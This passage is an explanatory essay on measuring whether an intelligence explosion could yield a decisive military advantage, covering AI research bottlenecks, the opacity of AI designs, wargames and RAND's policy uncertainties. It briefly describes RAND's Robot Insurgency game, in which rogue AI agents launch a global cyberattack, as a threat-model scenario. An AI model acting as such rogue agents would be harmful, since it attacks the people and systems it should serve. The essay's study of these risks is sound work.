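| Speed | Progress when AI labour grows but the chips for experiments don't | Much faster progress | Slightly faster progress | AI companies have data but publish little |
| Speed | Time from an AI design to working hardware | Falls almost as fast as design time | Hardly falls | Apparently nobody |
| Opacity | Time from an AI result to an independent human account | Grows with each generation of models | Stays at weeks or months | Scattered reports only |
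| Opacity | How well engineers predict an AI design's failures | Badly, even with time and AI help | About as well as for human designs | Apparently nobody |
| Superiority | Losses in exercises between equally skilled forces with equipment decades apart | Keep rising as the gap widens | Level off as the weaker side adapts | Armed forces, for small gaps |
| Superiority | Time to counter an attack that AI found | Longer than the time between new attacks | Shorter, because defenders use AI too | Security companies, in part |
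| Lead | Time until a second developer matches a new ability | Long enough to use the ability | Too short to use it | Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI, for released models |

### Better data on research speed

Estimates of r still range from well below 1, where the feedback loop dies away, to above 3. To narrow that range, Chan and colleagues want to know how AI companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Some companies voluntarily publish related figures, but current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the AI systems a company uses for its own research or don't specify which figures it must report.

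Researchers also need to decide which kind of efficiency to measure. Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on the cost of running a finished model. That cost has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because chips have become cheaper. Nobody knows whether r is similar for training efficiency and running efficiency.

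A company could test how much experiments limit progress by giving two research teams the same chips for experiments but giving one team ten times as many AI researchers. If experiments hardly limit progress, the larger team should advance almost ten times as fast. The two bottleneck formulas described earlier, one in which labour makes up a third of the research input and one with a 30-fold limit, predict much smaller gains.

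| AI researchers | Speed-up if labour is a third of the input | Speed-up with a 30-fold limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times as many | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 100 | 23 |

The trial could therefore show that a bottleneck exists, but not whether it sets an absolute limit, because the two formulas give very different results only with far more researchers than any trial could include. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have checked such formulas only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the formulas may fail at the rates of an intelligence explosion.

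Companies could also find out from their own records whether experiments need ever more computing power. They could rank 50 past improvements by how much each helped small models, then compare that ranking with the one for their largest models. The better the rankings match, the less a shortage of chips would hold research back.

### How long does it take people to understand an AI result?

A researcher could measure how opaque AI results are by timing how long people take to explain them. A fair measurement requires choosing the results in advance, because experts tend to study results that interest them and publish an account when they succeed. The researcher could draw 50 of OpenAI's 372 families of results at random and record when someone outside the company first explains each one to other specialists. Results that nobody has explained must stay in the sample, since leaving them out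 would make people look faster than they are. Some will remain unexplained because nobody cares about them, so the researcher would have to pay specialists to try.

Weapons are physical devices, so a trial with engineers would be more relevant. An AI system could design 30 small devices, such as antennas, pumps and drone motors. The organisers would add 30 devices designed by people, similar in purpose and performance but unfamiliar to the participants. Each device would go to two teams of three engineers, with a coin toss deciding which team gets AI help, giving four groups of 30 teams. The helper would be a model about six months older than the one that designed the devices, to represent a rival that is somewhat behind.

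The teams have four weeks with the full design and a working copy. The organisers then take the AI helper away and set four tasks:

- Predicting: the organisers have already tested the device in 40 conditions, such as heat, salt spray and radio interference, and it failed in half of them. The team predicts the result for each condition, so guessing would score about 50%.
- Explaining: the team writes an account of how the device works, and other engineers who have seen only that account make the same predictions. A fluent but empty explanation wouldn't help them.
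- Rebuilding: the team makes a working version without one of the original materials, so tracing the design isn't enough.
- Countering: the team looks for a cheap way to make the device fail, and the organisers record how long it takes.

People who think AI designs would be opaque to humans would expect teams to predict failures much less accurately for AI designs than for human ones, perhaps 55% correct against 80%, with AI help making little difference. Sceptics would expect a small gap, or one that AI help nearly closes. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, 30 teams per group would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about nine points.

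The countering task is the most relevant to whether opacity helps win a conflict. If teams couldn't explain the AI designs but disabled them as quickly as the human ones, opacity would have little military importance, at least for devices like these. If disabling the AI designs took several times as long, that would be good evidence that an opponent's lack of understanding helps an attacker.

Testing the teams again after six months would show whether they only needed more time, and repeating the trial with each new generation of AI would show whether the gap was growing. No trial could prove that people would never understand a design. The first round would take about 28 years of engineers' time, which is a lot for an academic study but little for a defence ministry. The chess study described earlier is a small step towards such a trial.

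### Exercises with newer weapons on one side

Armed forces have run exercises with newer weapons on one side. In Northern Edge, held in Alaska in 2006, a side that included the new F-22 stealth fighter flew against F-15s, F-16s and F/A-18 Super Hornets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Raptor in the Real World*, the F-22's side scored 241 simulated kills and lost two aircraft, both F-15s. The U.S. Air Force reported a score of 144 to 0 for the first week. In most missions, F-22s made up only a quarter to a third of the aircraft on their side.

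This is good evidence that a technology can give one side superiority even when the other side understands it. The F-15 entered service about 30 years before the F-22, though the Super Hornet preceded it by only a few years. Both sides came from the American armed forces, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain much of the result. The losing pilots also knew in principle why a stealth aircraft is hard to see on radar. But the score covers only fights in the air. In a real war, an enemy that couldn't find F-22s in flight could attack their runways or fuel, and would have months to adapt.

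An army could extend this kind of test by staging exercises between equally trained crews with equipment 10, 30 and 50 years apart, since much old equipment is still in storage. If the losses of the crews with older equipment rose abruptly as the gap widened, that would support the idea that a wide enough gap overwhelms skill. But even a 50-year gap would be only half the century of progress that proponents have in mind.

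Planners have also used war games to explore the effects of future technology. *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series: Lessons Learned Report* (Vickers and Martinage, 2001) describes games played for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. The games simulated wars between the United States and a large rival modelled on a rising China, set after the military technology then emerging had fully matured. The designers left the year unspecified to avoid arguments about when each weapon would arrive. Both sides had advanced technology, so the games can't show what happens when only one does.

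### What recent AI wargames can tell us

The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 comes closer to a conflict between unequal sides. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that executives from 14 technology companies discussed a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy's AI kept adapting its cyberattacks, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. The exercise was a seminar without a detailed simulation, and the attacker's superior speed was a premise, so the discussion couldn't test it. Officers still left wanting a policy on when AI agents may act without human approval.

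*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a simulation of an AI crisis by RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Players acting as senior American officials first learned that China was starting a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Players who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action. The exercise suggests that belief in a decisive lead can affect the risk of war, but it didn't test whether that belief is correct.

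A companion scenario, Robot Insurgency, covers conflict between people and AI systems. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times, asking players to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* synthesis of 26 later games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, lists the capabilities and plans that players thought they would need. Girven, who also works on the games, says they are meant to improve preparedness, not to make predictions. The games would be poor evidence about who would win even with many more runs, because the designers decide what the rogue agents can do.

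Better simulation doesn't solve this problem. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe Global 21, the largest game the US Naval War College has ever run. Detailed simulations of ships, sensors and their surroundings helped the umpires decide which vessels each side could find and track. But a programmer can't simulate a sensor or weapon based on physics nobody knows, and an umpire who assigns an effect to one has largely decided the game already.

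Using AI systems as players makes many more runs possible but adds other difficulties. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and changing the game's objectives changed the outcome. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns that when language models both play and judge a game, the models' words determine both what each side attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin also lists a lack of strategic imagination among the failures. This is especially serious for the opacity premise, since a model that repeats familiar ideas about war would make an unforeseen weapon look less likely than it is.

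A different kind of game could still measure how much understanding matters. The designers would invent a weapon that follows hidden but consistent rules, such as disabling any vehicle that stays within a kilometre of another for ten minutes. They would run three versions many times with different players: one without the weapon, one where the defenders know its rules, and one where they have to work them out from their losses. Suppose the attackers win 50% of the games without the weapon, 80% against defenders who know the rules and 85% against those who don't. The weapon would add 30 percentage points to the attackers' win rate, and the defenders' ignorance only another five. If the attackers won just 55% against defenders who know the rules, ignorance would account for most of their advantage. The numbers would depend on the invented weapon, so the designers would need to try many kinds.

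### Timing countermeasures, hardware and imitation

Cyberattacks are the easiest place to measure how fast defenders respond. For each flaw that an AI system finds, researchers could record when someone could first exploit it, when the software's maker released a fix, and when most users had installed it. Security companies already track parts of this sequence. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the Army's cyber command, told Breaking Defense that just telling people to "patch faster" is unrealistic. If AI shortens the time to build an attack from weeks to hours but installing the fix still takes a month, attackers gain. Sceptics would expect defenders' AI to find most flaws before the software is released and to install fixes automatically.

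For hardware, the useful evidence would be records of when an AI system finished a design, when the first prototype worked and when customers could rely on the product. These records should include failed designs, because leaving them out would exaggerate the speed. Of the AI designs described earlier, engineers have built the wireless chips but not the gravitational-wave detectors. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) mentions that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to create new viruses that infect and kill bacteria, so biology may move from design to working sample faster than most heavy engineering.

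The same article argues that AI discoveries will spread quickly to America's rivals, so America will have little time to turn each one into a lasting advantage. This suggests comparing how long a government takes to put a discovery into service with how long a rival takes to reproduce it. If imitation takes six months and deployment takes three years, the discoverer gains little from being first. Present estimates of the lag between AI models cover only imitation, not deployment.

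For each route to dominance, Pimpale proposes asking how ready the technology is, what materials it requires, how long the attacker must control the AI and what could counter it. The answers could serve as warning signs. For example, large orders for rocket engines would be better evidence about missile defence than another rise in a model's mathematics score. A cyberweapon needs no unusual materials, so a lack of suspicious purchases would not be evidence that nobody is building one.

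### Why some evidence misleads

When weapons are kept secret, failing to find one can be almost worthless as evidence that it doesn't exist. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which can deter an opponent, from covert ones, which stop working once the opponent knows about them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a decisive covert weapon, and a 90% chance that the rival could hide it if it did. Finding no trace of the weapon lowers the first estimate only to about 18%. Officials who want a larger budget can also exaggerate by hinting at secret breakthroughs that outsiders can't check.

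Easy tests hide differences between strong systems. If one AI system scores 97% on a test and another scores 99%, the second may be slightly better or vastly better, and only harder questions can show which. Military exercises have the same problem. The F-22 scored 144 to 0 in an exercise, but a fighter twice as capable could have had the same score, so the result can't show how far ahead the F-22 was. A harder exercise, with more opponents or better enemy radar, would reveal more than repeating the same one.

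Some evidence can't exist before an intelligence explosion. No country has ever fought another while a century ahead in military progress, and no AI company has yet automated all of its research. Smaller cases can test only parts of the argument. Believers could always reply that the gap in a failed test was too small, so they should say beforehand how large a gap they think is decisive. Sceptics should also say beforehand what result would change their minds.

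### RAND's five uncertainties

Governments have to act before these measurements exist. RAND's September 2026 strategy paper for the United States treats whether a decisive strategic advantage is achievable as one of five main uncertainties. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises them in *Import AI 473* (2026):

- Danger: how soon AI becomes so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits.
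- Coexistence: whether people and AI systems can reach a stable balance.
- Restraint: whether people can cooperate to limit AI development.
- Decisive strategic advantage: whether one actor can build a decisive lead over its competitors.
- Suppression: whether controls on technology can stop domestic or foreign AI projects.

The answers favour different policies. If a decisive advantage is achievable and the United States expects to keep it, acting alone may make sense. If AI spreads too easily for anyone to hold such an advantage, no single country can dictate terms to the world. Even a country that could win a decisive advantage could still be wrong to pursue it, because coexistence with the AI might prove impossible.

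RAND compares seven strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified worldwide halt, and unrestricted acceleration. In a video for RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen argues that each relies on assumptions nobody has confirmed, and that committing too early or too late would remove options. The paper therefore recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, and develop ways to verify possible agreements. It would also modernise its security institutions and prepare emergency plans.

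Most of these measures would be useful whether or not a decisive advantage is possible. Better monitoring would also provide some of the missing evidence. Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage. Clark stresses that keeping options open costs money, and compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

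The advice leaves open when to stop waiting. Some options also conflict, since a secret programme to win a decisive lead would make it harder to persuade China to accept inspections. A government could reduce the uncertainty about timing by deciding in advance which observations would change its policy. For example, it could agree to seek limits on automated AI research if the pace passed a stated threshold, or to disperse its nuclear forces if tests showed that AI could track them. Chan and colleagues argue that governments need to make such preparations beforehand because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.
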